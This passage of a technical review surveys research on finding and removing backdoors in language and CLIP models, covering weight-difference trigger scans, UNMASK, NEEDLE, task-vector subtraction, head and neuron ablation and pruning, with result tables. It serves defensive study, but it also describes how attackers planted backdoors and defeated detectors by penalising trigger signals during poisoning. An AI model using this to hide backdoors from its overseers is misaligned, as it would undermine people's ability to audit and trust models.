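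An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, the only one they tested it on, even the mildest version cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Stronger versions hid the signal better but damaged the backdoor further.

The anchor doesn't have to be the model the suspect was made from, so the method could in principle examine a suspect base model. The defender would need a clean anchor from a different family, because a closely related model might have the same backdoor. But unrelated models also differ in harmless ways, such as which requests they refuse, and those differences could look like a hidden behaviour.

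### Reading the change in the weights

If a defender trusts the base and suspects only the fine-tuned version, they can subtract one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

The result contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including any backdoor it added. Khilar's method looks in it for the trigger without running the suspect. For each token k in the vocabulary, it calculates

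σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · v(k)‖

Here v(k) is the vector representing the token as it enters a given layer of the base model, and the average is over the matrices applied to that vector there. A large σ(k) means that fine-tuning greatly changed the layer's response to that token.

On its own, σ(k) says little, because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes at least five clean fine-tunes and measures how unusual each token's score is:

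z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / sd(k)

where μ(k) and sd(k) are the token's mean and standard deviation across pairs of clean fine-tunes. The method takes each token's highest z over the early layers and reports the top token, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments.

When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, the top token was part of the trigger. The training data also included decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so the method wasn't just finding unusual phrases.

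Those models had only about 360 million weights and a simple task, answering questions about capital cities. An attacker who knows the formula can also defeat the method. When Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's score during poisoning, the method failed on both backdoors tested, while ASR stayed at 100% and clean accuracy didn't change.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested related methods on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Their best method translates the main directions of the weight change into words, and its top ten words included one describing the hidden behaviour in 11 of 12 settings. Another method, which searches for the trigger, ranked it first or second when the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data. But it ranked the trigger just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning trained the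 model to detect a phrase, but the defender still has to run the model to find out what the phrase does.

Weight changes can also reveal what a backdoor does without revealing its trigger. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a language model read a one-page summary of the changes to a coding model with 270 million weights. The language model flagged 40 of 47 models with a backdoor that sent web requests to the wrong address, and correctly described that address in all 40 cases. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, and it found none of 48 backdoors in low-rank adapters. It found more backdoors when it read a comparison of the coding model's outputs before and after the changes on six example tasks, catching 46 of the 47 and 41 of the 48.

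A defender may know a backdoor's behaviour but not its trigger. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the situation that sets off a known bad action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Subtracting the base's weights doesn't help when the base itself may have a backdoor. If a fine-tuned version inherits that backdoor unchanged, the backdoor is in both W_suspect and W_base and cancels out, so the fine-tuned model could pass the comparison while its backdoor still worked. Subtraction is useful for checking whether someone who fine-tuned or repackaged a sound model added something to it. To check the base this way, the defender would need an earlier copy of it that they trust.

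### Using a recovered trigger for repair

The simplest way to use a recovered trigger is to filter it out of incoming prompts. Khilar compared this with editing the weights so that the early layers no longer respond to the recovered token. Across six backdoors, the filter cut the attack success rate from 100% to an average of 5%, and the edit cut it to 10%. But a filter protects only the products that run it, so a developer who publishes a base model needs to repair the weights themselves.

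*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, a method that both finds the trigger and removes the backdoor. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, predicting many tokens at once, whereas ordinary language models write one token after another. UNMASK needs no report of a failure, but it can't find the trigger from the weights alone. It checks prompts as they arrive and can find the trigger only when a prompt contains it.

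For each token in a prompt, UNMASK calculates

suspicion = influence × m / (m + c)

A trigger should affect the answer strongly and have little to do with the rest of the prompt. The method measures a token's influence by blanking it out and checking how much the predicted answer changes. The other factor measures how badly the token fits its surroundings. It compares c, the probability the model gives the token when the rest of the prompt is visible, with m, the probability when the whole prompt is blank. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "sudo" has m = 0.001 and c = 0.0001 in a question about cooking. The factor is then about 0.91. For a word that the rest of the prompt makes likely, with m = 0.001 and c = 0.5, it is about 0.002.

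Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean prompts, it caught 99.3% of triggered prompts and identified the right token more than 99% of the time.

To remove the backdoor, they make two copies of the poisoned model. One is a frozen teacher, which sees each prompt x without the trigger. The other is a student, which sees the prompt both with and without it. Training minimises

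Σ KL(T_j(x) ‖ S_j(x ⊕ t)) + β × Σ KL(T_j(x) ‖ S_j(x))

where T_j and S_j are the teacher's and student's predicted probabilities at position j of the answer, t is the recovered trigger, and β is 1. The sums run over all 128 positions, while the whole answer is still blank. The two sums turn Kim and colleagues' two conditions for removal into a training objective, the first for triggered prompts and the second for clean ones. The poisoned model can be the teacher because it behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so the defender needs neither a clean model nor correct answers.

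The repair used 512 unlabelled prompts and 600 training steps, and changed only a low-rank adapter. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%. Another language model rated the quality of answers to clean prompts from 1 to 5, and the average rating went from 3.57 to 3.56. Backdoors that switched off safety behaviour were the hardest to remove, with 4% to 5% of attacks still succeeding. The largest drop in quality, from 3.76 to 3.38, was in a model that had inserted the attacker's content into its answers.

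Wang and colleagues don't report the quality of answers to triggered prompts after repair, so we can't tell from the test whether those answers are as good as the clean ones. The objective is directly designed to make them so, though, whereas Patcher trains the model to refuse.

UNMASK finds triggers using the model's ability to fill in a blank anywhere in a prompt, which ordinary language models lack. Its training objective doesn't need this ability, so a defender could probably adapt it to an ordinary model and use a trigger from a scanner like Bullwinkel and colleagues'. The training would then have to work with trigger fragments such as "MENT", whereas Wang and colleagues' main removal tests used single-token triggers that UNMASK had nearly always located correctly.

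## Editing the backdoor out of the weights directly

A defender who has the trigger can train the model to ignore it, as Wang and colleagues did with UNMASK. But training changes many weights at once, and some of those changes may affect unrelated behaviour. Several teams have instead tried to remove the backdoor from the weights directly. If it takes up only a narrow part of the model, a defender can find and subtract that part, leaving the rest almost unchanged.

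The part of the model responsible for the backdoor could be a direction in its activations, a direction in its weights, or a small set of its components. Editing that part is difficult because the model's ordinary behaviour may also depend on it.

### Finding the backdoor's direction

A language model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers. Every layer adds to these numbers twice, first with attention and then with an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Each addition is the output of a weight matrix, so a defender can control what the layer is able to add by editing those matrices.

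The list of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. NEEDLE, the method of Kim and colleagues, assumes that a backdoor shows up as movement along one direction in that space. To find the direction, they usually run the backdoored model on 100 prompts, with and without the trigger, and average the activations over the tokens of its responses. At each layer they compute

δ = μ_triggered − μ_ordinary

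where the two μ's are the average activations. They then remove the part of δ that points the same way as μ_ordinary, because ordinary answers need it, and scale what is left to length 1. The result is the backdoor direction b.

The obvious edit is to stop the layer from adding anything along b:

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Here W is an output matrix, and bᵀW measures how much each column of W adds along b. Kim and colleagues tried this plain removal on a Gemma model with a backdoor that made it reply "You are stupid!". The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 5.5%, but the edit also removed part of the model's ability to refuse, and the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose by 14 percentage points.

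This happened because the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse requests. It isn't obvious why an insult would resemble a refusal, though both replace a helpful answer with an unhelpful one.

### Removing the backdoor but keeping refusal

Kim and colleagues find the refusal directions by comparing 100 answers in which the model refused a harmful request with 100 in which it complied. The average difference gives the main direction. They add three more, which capture how individual pairs of answers differ from that average. They call the space spanned by these four directions the refusal subspace.

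The three extra directions strongly affect refusal. When the team removed the main direction from the activations at one middle layer of Gemma, the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 95.3% to 48.4%. Removing only the three extra directions lowered it to 26.6%. Equally large changes in random directions left it at 64% or higher in both tests.

NEEDLE protects all four. Let R be the matrix whose columns are the refusal directions, and let u be the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace:

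u = b − R(Rᵀb)

The edit is then

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / |u|²

Subtracting multiples of u can't change the refusal component, because u has no refusal component. The subtraction still removes the backdoor component completely, because bᵀu = |u|² and so bᵀW′ = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), the backdoor direction is b = (0.6, 0.8), and one column of the weight matrix is (1, 1). The column's backdoor component is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Plain removal subtracts 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12). NEEDLE uses u = (0, 0.8), with |u|² = 0.64, and subtracts (1.4 / 0.64) × (0, 0.8) = (0, 1.75).

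| | Weight column | Backdoor component | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Plain removal | (0.16, −0.12) | 0 | 0.16 |
| NEEDLE | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 1 |

Both edits remove the backdoor component, but plain removal also destroys 84% of the refusal component.

To do this, NEEDLE has to change the weights more than plain removal does. In the example, the column moved by 1.75 instead of 1.4, entirely in the unprotected dimension. If c is the cosine similarity between b and the refusal subspace, the NEEDLE edit is 1/√(1 − c²) times as long as plain removal. In the example, c is 0.6 and the factor is 1.25. Kim and colleagues measured average overlaps as high as 0.86, at which the factor is almost 2. If b lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

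The formula keeps refusal intact in one matrix at a time, but an edit to layer 12 changes the input to layer 13, so the refusal component of the activations can drift even if every matrix passes the test on its own. Kim and colleagues therefore edit layers 12 to 34 in order. After each layer, they run the partly edited model on a stored set of prompts and answers, compare its refusal components with those of the unedited model, and adjust the MLP's output matrix to correct the difference. They calculate the adjustment by ridge regression, which penalises large changes, and don't let the adjustment add anything along b.

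### How NEEDLE compares with fine-tuning

The main tests used a Gemma and a Qwen model, each with about 4 billion weights. The team planted three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing ordinary requests, and inserting a fixed API key (a kind of password for software services) into code. Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and the other by a phrase giving the current year, giving six attacks per model.

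The table gives averages over the six attacks. Capability loss is the relative fall in scores on standard tests, so a negative number means the scores improved. The change in harmful answers is in percentage points. "Fine-tuning with the trigger" means training on ordinary prompts that contain the trigger, paired with their normal answers. CROW and BD-VAX are fine-tuning methods that don't require knowing the trigger.

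| Model | Repair | ASR | Capability loss | Change in harmful answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 99.50% | – | – | – |
| Gemma | NEEDLE | 1.67% | 0.48% | +3.95 | 0.03 |
| Gemma | Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | −0.77% | +1.44 | 0.54 |
| Gemma | Fine-tuning with the trigger | 29.42% | −0.70% | +5.96 | 0.50 |
| Gemma | CROW | 5.00% | 14.80% | +19.78 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | BD-VAX | 37.58% | −1.64% | +6.49 | 0.73 |
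| Qwen | None | 99.08% | – | – | – |
| Qwen | NEEDLE | 5.00% | 0.72% | −3.74 | 0.11 |
| Qwen | Clean fine-tuning | 65.42% | −2.00% | −2.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen | Fine-tuning with the trigger | 29.58% | −1.90% | +3.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen | CROW | 63.25% | 4.49% | +3.55 | 0.38 |
| Qwen | BD-VAX | 27.75% | −3.89% | +1.35 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE has the lowest ASR on both models and changes their ordinary output far less than the other methods do. CROW's ASR on Gemma is close to NEEDLE's, but CROW greatly reduces the model's capability and safety.

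The averages overstate NEEDLE's advantage over fine-tuning with the trigger. Fine-tuning used the same 100 general-purpose prompts for every attack, but the API-key backdoor fires only on coding requests. Training the model to ignore the trigger in other requests did little to stop this backdoor, and ASR on the API-key attacks stayed between 84% and 91.5%. NEEDLE used coding prompts to find its direction and reduced ASR on those attacks to zero. On the other four attacks, fine-tuning left an ASR of at most 1%, while NEEDLE left up to 15.5%. If its training data had included some coding prompts, fine-tuning might well have matched NEEDLE's ASR, though it would probably still have changed the model's ordinary output more.

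Qwen's apparent gain in safety also comes from a single attack, on which harmful answers fell by 28.5 points. Harmful answers rose by an average of 1.2 points on the other five attacks.

For the insult backdoor, what remained after NEEDLE was mostly background noise. On Gemma with the "BadMagic" trigger, for example, 3% of triggered answers still counted as attacks, but so did 3% of answers to clean prompts. At layer 30 of Gemma, the trigger had moved the activations about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction, and the edit returned them to where they are on clean prompts. This is better evidence of a real repair than a low ASR alone.

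### Why a backdoor that refuses is the hardest to remove

NEEDLE did worst on the backdoor that makes the model refuse ordinary requests. After repair, the attack success rates for the two triggers were 0% and 6.5% on Gemma, and 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen. The method has to delete what the trigger adds while protecting the model's ability to refuse, and these goals conflict when the trigger adds a refusal.

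Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how they estimate b for this attack. They ran the normal answer to each clean prompt through the model twice, once after the clean prompt and once after the triggered one. Since the answer is identical both times, any difference in the activations comes from the trigger. Comparing the model's triggered answers with its ordinary ones would mostly have measured the difference between refusing and helping. But the difference caused by the trigger is much weaker than for the insult backdoor, so the direction is harder to estimate.

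Fine-tuning with the trigger cut the success rate of these attacks to 0.5%, but it increased harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 points for NEEDLE. A developer would have to choose between a model that sometimes refuses a harmless request when someone types the trigger and one that more often helps anyone with dangerous requests, and the first is usually the lesser problem.

The team also tested NEEDLE's components separately, using the insult backdoor on Gemma. Removing the backdoor without protecting any refusal directions raised harmful answers by 14.0 points. Protecting only the main refusal direction reduced the rise to 11.6 points, and protecting all four reduced it to 6.7. Adding the layer-by-layer correction reduced it to 5.8, a difference of six or seven answers out of 749, so most of the improvement over protecting one direction came from protecting all four.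 Editing every layer removed the backdoor completely and raised harmful answers by 2 points, but the capability loss grew from 0.2% to about 4%.

The method also worked on a larger Gemma model with 12 billion weights, where ASR fell from 100% to 0.5%, and on backdoors planted by training all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter. These extra tests covered only the insult. Kim and colleagues leave open whether later fine-tuning could restore a removed backdoor, and whether an attacker could design one that doesn't line up with a single direction.

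### Subtracting a task vector

NEEDLE searches the activations for a direction and then edits the weights to match, whereas Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, search the weights of CLIP models directly.

Their method uses task vectors. A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Earlier researchers found that adding this vector to a model's weights can give it the skill, and subtracting the vector can remove it. This isn't guaranteed to work, because a network's output doesn't depend on its weights in a simple additive way. It works when the vectors for different tasks point in sufficiently separate directions, so that adding or subtracting one has little effect on the other tasks.

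Abdelraheem and colleagues treat the backdoor as one task and ordinary classification as another. To estimate the backdoor's vector, they do something that sounds like a mistake: they take the backdoored model and train it further on the attack, using only triggered pictures with the attacker's label. If θ is the backdoored model's weights and θ⁺ is its weights after this extra training, then

τ = θ⁺ − θ

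θ_repaired = θ − ατ

The extra training shifts the weights in a direction that strengthens the backdoor, so the defender moves them in the opposite direction, by an amount set by the number α. The backdoor survives if α is too small, and ordinary performance suffers if it is too large. The defender chooses α by trying a range of values on a separate set of images.

The first tests used CLIP models fine-tuned on three image collections with three kinds of trigger: a square patch, noise over the whole image, and slight warping. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 91% and 100% before repair. Subtraction using the true trigger and 2,000 triggered images lowered it to less than 2% in all nine combinations, and the models kept 95% to 99% of their clean accuracy.

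In a harder test, the attacker planted the backdoors with 500,000 image-caption pairs, and the defender used 1,500 triggered pairs. The test measured how well CLIP classified ImageNet pictures from the class names alone. The table compares subtraction with CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean pairs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Trigger | Before repair | CleanCLIP | Subtraction, known trigger | Subtraction, recovered trigger |
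|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 61.69% / 84.48% | 51.41% / 4.11% | 59.28% / 0.38% | 60.29% / 0.33% |
| Noise | 61.39% / 99.67% | 51.02% / 0.05% | 60.46% / 0.09% | 55.56% / 0.90% |
| Warping | 61.32% / 93.12% | 51.09% / 0.04% | 60.14% / 0.05% | 56.85% / 0.64% |

CleanCLIP removes these backdoors almost as well, but it lowers the model's accuracy by about ten points, compared with one or two for subtraction with the known trigger.

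For the last column, the defender starts with clean pictures and no knowledge of the attack. The DECREE tool searches for a small pattern that gives any picture nearly the same feature vector. The defender adds that pattern to clean pictures, sees which class the model assigns them to, and uses the results as triggered examples. The recovered pattern doesn't have to look much like the real trigger. A small pattern was enough to remove backdoors based on noise and warping, which spread over the whole picture. Mudjacking largely failed on a faint trigger that also covered the whole picture. Subtraction may work with a less accurate pattern because it needs only an input that sets off the same behaviour.

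Choosing α is harder with a recovered pattern, because the defender can measure only how often that pattern works, not how often the real trigger does. Abdelraheem and colleagues noticed that the real ASR kept falling after the recovered pattern had stopped working, so they kept increasing α for about ten more steps, unless clean accuracy dropped too far. For the smaller CLIP model in the table, they required clean accuracy to stay above 90% of its earlier level. For a larger CLIP model, they required 98%. The patch backdoor in that model still had an ASR of 15.28%, possibly because the stricter limit stopped the subtraction too early.

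As with Mudjacking, the removal step can work on an attack that the trigger-finding step misses. DECREE doesn't detect BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its patch specifically for CLIP, so a defender without the trigger has nothing to subtract. With the true trigger, subtraction cut BadCLIP's attack success rate on the larger model from 99.97% to 0.14%.

Gradient ascent, a simpler alternative, trains the model to stop giving the attacker's label. With the true trigger, it did about as well as subtraction after one or two passes over the data, but clean accuracy often dropped sharply with longer training. With the recovered pattern, the noise backdoor still worked 76.40% of the time on the smaller model. Subtraction is steadier because it moves the weights in a fixed direction and only the distance changes.

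One vector can also repair several models. A vector estimated on an ImageNet classifier lowered ASR to at most 5% on classifiers for two other image collections, even when the attacker had used the same trigger for a different label. All these classifiers came from the same CLIP model and had the same kind of backdoor. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 74.81% to 62.91%, so a vector taken from another model can be much less precise than one estimated on the model being repaired.

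The main results give ASR and clean accuracy, but not accuracy under the trigger.

### Switching off attention heads and neurons

Some researchers look for particular components instead of directions. Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, and a model with 7 billion weights has roughly a thousand heads in total. If only a few carry the backdoor, the defender can set their outputs to zero.

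To find these heads, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, record each head's average output when the trigger is present, paste it into the model while it processes a clean prompt, and measure how much more likely the attacker's output becomes. They then switch off the 32 heads with the largest effect, about 3% of the total. They also sum those heads' average outputs into a "backdoor vector", which they subtract from the activations at a single layer while the model runs. The table shows ASR, with the vector applied at whichever layer worked best.

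| Model | Backdoor | Before | 32 heads off | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Wrong news category | 100% | 9.68% | 1.61% |
| Llama 2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 69.53% | 4.69% |
| Llama 2 | Jailbreak | 75.78% | 3.52% | 0.39% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Wrong news category | 91.94% | 30.65% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 90.62% | 25.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Jailbreak | 78.91% | 54.30% | 55.86% |

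The paper's headline result, that switching off 3% of the attention heads cuts the attack success rate by more than 90%, holds in two of the six cases. Switching them off barely lowers the rate for the fixed refusal.

Some of the low attack success rates (ASRs) are misleading. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, repeated the fixed-refusal tests and got similar ASRs, then used another language model to judge the answers. The original ASR counted only one exact sentence of refusal. With 32 heads switched off, the Llama model often began with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", which counted as a cure. When every kind of refusal was counted, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time. When the replication subtracted the vector at the layer with the lowest ASR, 69.5% of Llama's answers were a slightly shortened version of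 the same refusal. At a better layer, 30% of triggered answers were good, compared with about 66% without the trigger. Switching off heads also made both models refuse some harmless requests that had no trigger.

This problem is less likely to affect Kim and colleagues' results. For their refusal backdoor, they treated any answer containing phrases such as "sorry" or "as an AI" as a successful attack, so they would usually have counted a reworded refusal too.

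Attention heads may also be the wrong unit to edit. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel traced backdoors mainly to the MLPs in early layers. They could remove, insert or change a backdoor by replacing those MLPs with simplified versions. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on *Backdoor Attribution*, later moved to individual neurons in *SafeSeek*. They gave every neuron an on/off switch and trained the switches on 100 examples to make the model answer triggered prompts normally while turning off as few neurons as possible.

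On a Llama model with a fixed-refusal backdoor, this method switched off 0.42% of the neurons. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and to 0.4% on a different set of questions. The score on a maths test fell from 72.5% to 72.0%. The wording of triggered answers was about as close to the reference answers as it had been before the team planted the backdoor, so the model was answering again rather than refusing in another way. When the team switched off whole attention heads instead, 6.6% of attacks still succeeded, or 14.4% on the different set of questions.

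The method was less reliable when the trigger was a poetic writing style that made the model misclassify news stories. Llama's ASR was still 15.2% after repair, and 30.1% on stories from another source. In another test, the team left out a step that keeps the switches strictly on or off during training. ASR was again 0%, but the edit wrecked the model, and its maths score was also 0%.

### When a backdoor uses ordinary circuits

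Yu, Fu and colleagues conclude that backdoors are located in small, specialised circuits, separate from the model's general abilities, but evidence from a different kind of backdoor suggests the opposite.

Gaperon is a family of French-English language models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining so that others could study it. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another sequence makes it switch to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads that respond most to each trigger with the ten that matter most when the model continues ordinary French or German text.

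The Jaccard index measures this overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of distinct heads across the two. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 in models with 1 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion weights. For lists of ten, that means three to six shared heads, while chance would give an index below 0.01. The trigger seems to work largely by activating components the model already has for writing in French or German.

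A defender who switched off the shared heads would therefore risk damaging the model's ordinary language ability. Removing them made both triggered and ordinary German text harder for the model to predict. For French, removing them made no significant difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the models saw so much French in training that it is almost a default. If so, switching off these heads might not stop the French backdoor.

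NEEDLE's overlap with refusal is the same kind of problem, and some overlap is probably unavoidable. A backdoor that makes a model speak French has to use the model's knowledge of French, and one that switches off refusals has to act on refusal somehow. A defender can hope to cleanly remove only the part that recognises the trigger and passes the signal on.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced that signal through the Gaperon model with 8 billion weights. About ten attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's tokens, each accounting for at most about 3% of the effect. In many of the middle and later layers, a simple classifier trained to tell French from English activations still labels the triggered text as English, even though the backdoor depends on the signal there. The model turns the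 signal into French words only in the last layer's MLP, which handles it much as it handles ordinary French.

The middle layers therefore look like the best place to edit, since the signal has formed there but hasn't yet merged with ordinary French, though no one has shown that editing there works. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the activations at the trigger's last token, in any layer, the backdoor stopped, but the model sometimes wrote nonsense because those activations also carry information used to continue the sentence. An edit like NEEDLE's, which removes one direction and leaves the rest, might do less damage. But Kulumba's team couldn't confirm that the signal has its own direction, because ordinary French doesn't have a stable direction in the middle layers either.

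The last layer is also where a defender could most easily remove the wrong part of the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke the activations of Gaperon models into simpler features and ranked them by how much they contributed to the choice of French over English. Some late-layer features can rank highly because they help produce any French text, even though changing them doesn't control the backdoor.

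The attention heads that a backdoor relies on can also change. In a model studied in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), the most important heads for one trigger were in layers 5 and 11. After the researchers planted another backdoor, the most important ones were in layer 7 and, to some extent, layer 4. A list of heads to switch off in a base model may therefore be wrong after someone fine-tunes the model.

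How a backdoor got in could explain much of the disagreement about whether backdoors are separate from the rest of the model. The tests of NEEDLE, task vectors, *Backdoor Attribution* and *SafeSeek* all used backdoors that researchers had added to finished models by fine-tuning, often with a low-rank adapter and about a thousand examples. A small, late change may well stay in a narrow part of the model. Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining, along with everything else, which is closer to the case of a base model poisoned through its web text. In that case, there is much less evidence that a backdoor can be removed without damaging the rest of the model. Gaperon's backdoor only changes the output language, though, and Lasnier and colleagues say it is still an open question whether harmful backdoors use ordinary circuits in the same way.

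## Removal without knowing the trigger

NEEDLE and task-vector subtraction both need inputs that trigger the backdoor. Defenders often have only the model's weights and some clean data, so they have to guess how a backdoor differs from everything else the model has learned, and damage whatever fits the guess while protecting the rest.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR, so they can see whether a repair has made the model worse but not whether it has removed the backdoor. They therefore can't try several settings and keep the one that works best, which is a problem when a method depends on one well-chosen setting.

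### Pruning and shrinking the weights

One of the oldest guesses is that a backdoor sits in neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg based fine-pruning on this idea in 2018. The defender runs clean inputs through the model, deletes the neurons with the lowest activations, and fine-tunes the rest on clean data. Deleting the neurons should remove the backdoor, and fine-tuning should restore lost accuracy and weaken any part of the backdoor that shares neurons with ordinary behaviour.

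In *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023) tried the pruning step on backdoored copies of BERT. One of the attacks was NeuBA, the fixed-vector attack described earlier. They repaired the base model before fine-tuning it, as the operator of a model-sharing site might. Pruning the last layer, as in the original method, only lowered ASR on film reviews from 100% to 93%. Pruning heavily in every layer lowered it to 42%, but also lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 88.9%. Neurons with low activation on clean text aren't necessarily the ones the backdoor uses.

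Their own method, regularised continual pretraining, doesn't pick out neurons at all. It carries on with the model's original pretraining, which for BERT means filling in missing words, and adds a penalty on the size of the weights:

loss = Σ ‖Wᵢ‖ + pretraining loss

Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is the overall size of the weights in layer i. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero. Training on clean text counteracts this for the weights that ordinary language needs, because shrinking them would make the model worse at filling in words. The trigger never appears in that text, so the weights that only the trigger uses keep shrinking and the backdoor gradually fades.

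The table shows how each half of the loss affects BadPre, an attack that makes BERT misrepresent any text containing a trigger. The task again uses film reviews.

| Training on clean text | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 99.1% |
| Pretraining loss only | 91.8% | 95.1% |
| Weight penalty only | 82.6% | 18.7% |
| Both | 90.1% | 12.0% |

Further pretraining alone barely weakened the backdoor. With both terms, the remaining errors are probably mostly ordinary ones, because the model also gets about 10% of clean reviews wrong.

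The penalty must be strong enough to remove the backdoor without hurting accuracy. At a tenth of the usual strength, ASR stayed at 95.7%, and at one and a half times, accuracy dropped to 84.9%. A defender can manage this by raising the penalty until clean performance starts to suffer. The method also needs little data. The main tests used 20,000 plain texts, but with only 50, the most effective trigger's ASR still fell from 99.3% to 14.9%. The method even worked when the attacker had applied the same penalty while planting the backdoor.

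BERT is tiny by current standards, though, with about 110 million weights, and these tests measured only how well it classifies text. *Lethe* (2025) applies a related idea to larger language models. It trains a clean model on a small amount of data and merges that model's weights into the backdoored one to dilute the backdoor.

### CleanCLIP and the pretraining objective

CLIP learns by moving the feature vectors of a picture and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. An attacker who publishes pictures with a small patch, all captioned as bananas, teaches the model to link the patch with the word. CleanCLIP is based on the assumption that the backdoor depends on this link between pictures and words, and that training the model on pictures and text separately will weaken it.

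CleanCLIP fine-tunes the model on clean image-caption pairs, using CLIP's usual loss plus a second loss. The second loss pulls together the representations of two altered versions of the same picture, for example one cropped and one recoloured, and does the same for two versions of the same caption. The model then has to represent a picture by features that survive the alterations, so a trigger patch has less influence on the result. CleanCLIP worked in Abdelraheem and colleagues' tests, but it greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

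CleanCLIP's success depends on the objective used to train the original model. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective*, trained models on poisoned sets of 3 million and 6 million image-text pairs, using several training objectives, and then applied CleanCLIP. The stronger objectives produced models that were better at classifying images from class names alone, but CleanCLIP failed to remove the backdoor from those models, even after extensive tuning.

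The finding is a correlation and doesn't establish the cause. A stronger objective may already train the model on something like CleanCLIP's extra loss. Fine-tuning would then have little left to correct, for the same reason that familiar data barely weakened the backdoors in coding agents. Defenders usually download a finished model, so they can't choose its training objective, and developers have good reason to use the stronger one.

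### Training against a simulated trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can look for something that has a similar effect inside the model. The defender can use gradients to find a small shift in a prompt's embeddings that makes the model misbehave, then train the model to behave normally under that shift. Gradients can guide this search because embeddings, unlike words, can change gradually. BEEAR, CROW and RACER all use this method but define misbehaviour differently.

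According to Kim and colleagues' summary, BEEAR (2024) looks for a shift that brings out unwanted responses, then trains the model to give safe responses under that shift. The defender therefore needs some idea of what an unwanted response looks like. This is easy enough if the worry is a model that explains how to build weapons, but much harder if the backdoor inserts a password into code or puts a news story in the wrong category. None of the comparisons below includes BEEAR.

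CROW doesn't need a description of the bad behaviour. It assumes that in normal processing a token's activations change direction gradually from one layer to the next, and that a trigger causes abrupt turns. The size of a turn at layer l is

I = 1 − s(aₗ, aₗ₊₁)

where aₗ and aₗ₊₁ are the token's activations at neighbouring layers and s is cosine similarity, as before. CROW shifts the embeddings of clean prompts so as to make these turns larger, then fine-tunes the model to make them smaller again. The usual loss on clean answers protects ordinary behaviour.

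*Not All Tokens Are Equal* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, August 2026) presents RACER, which adapts this to models that take both pictures and text. Wei and colleagues compared backdoored models with clean ones and found that the extra turning appeared mostly in the deeper layers. It appeared mainly in the tokens of whichever input, picture or text, contained the trigger.

This is a problem for a method that averages over everything, because pictures take up far more tokens. LLaVA, one of the models they tested, uses 576 tokens for a picture, while the text usually has a few dozen. Suppose every picture token has a turn of 0.10, and a trigger raises the turn of 24 text tokens from 0.10 to 0.50. (The turns are invented.) The overall average only goes from 0.10 to 0.116, so a fivefold jump in the text nearly disappears. RACER averages the two groups separately:

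penalty = average turn over picture tokens + w × average turn over text tokens

and applies this only to the deeper layers. The weight w is 3 or 4, depending on the model. For each clean example, RACER takes 20 small steps to find the shift δ, within a fixed size limit, that makes the penalty as large as possible. It then updates the model's weights θ to lower the penalty under that shift. The whole problem is

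minimise over θ: ordinary loss + α × (largest penalty over small shifts δ)

where α sets how much the penalty counts. The repair needs 100 clean image-text examples.

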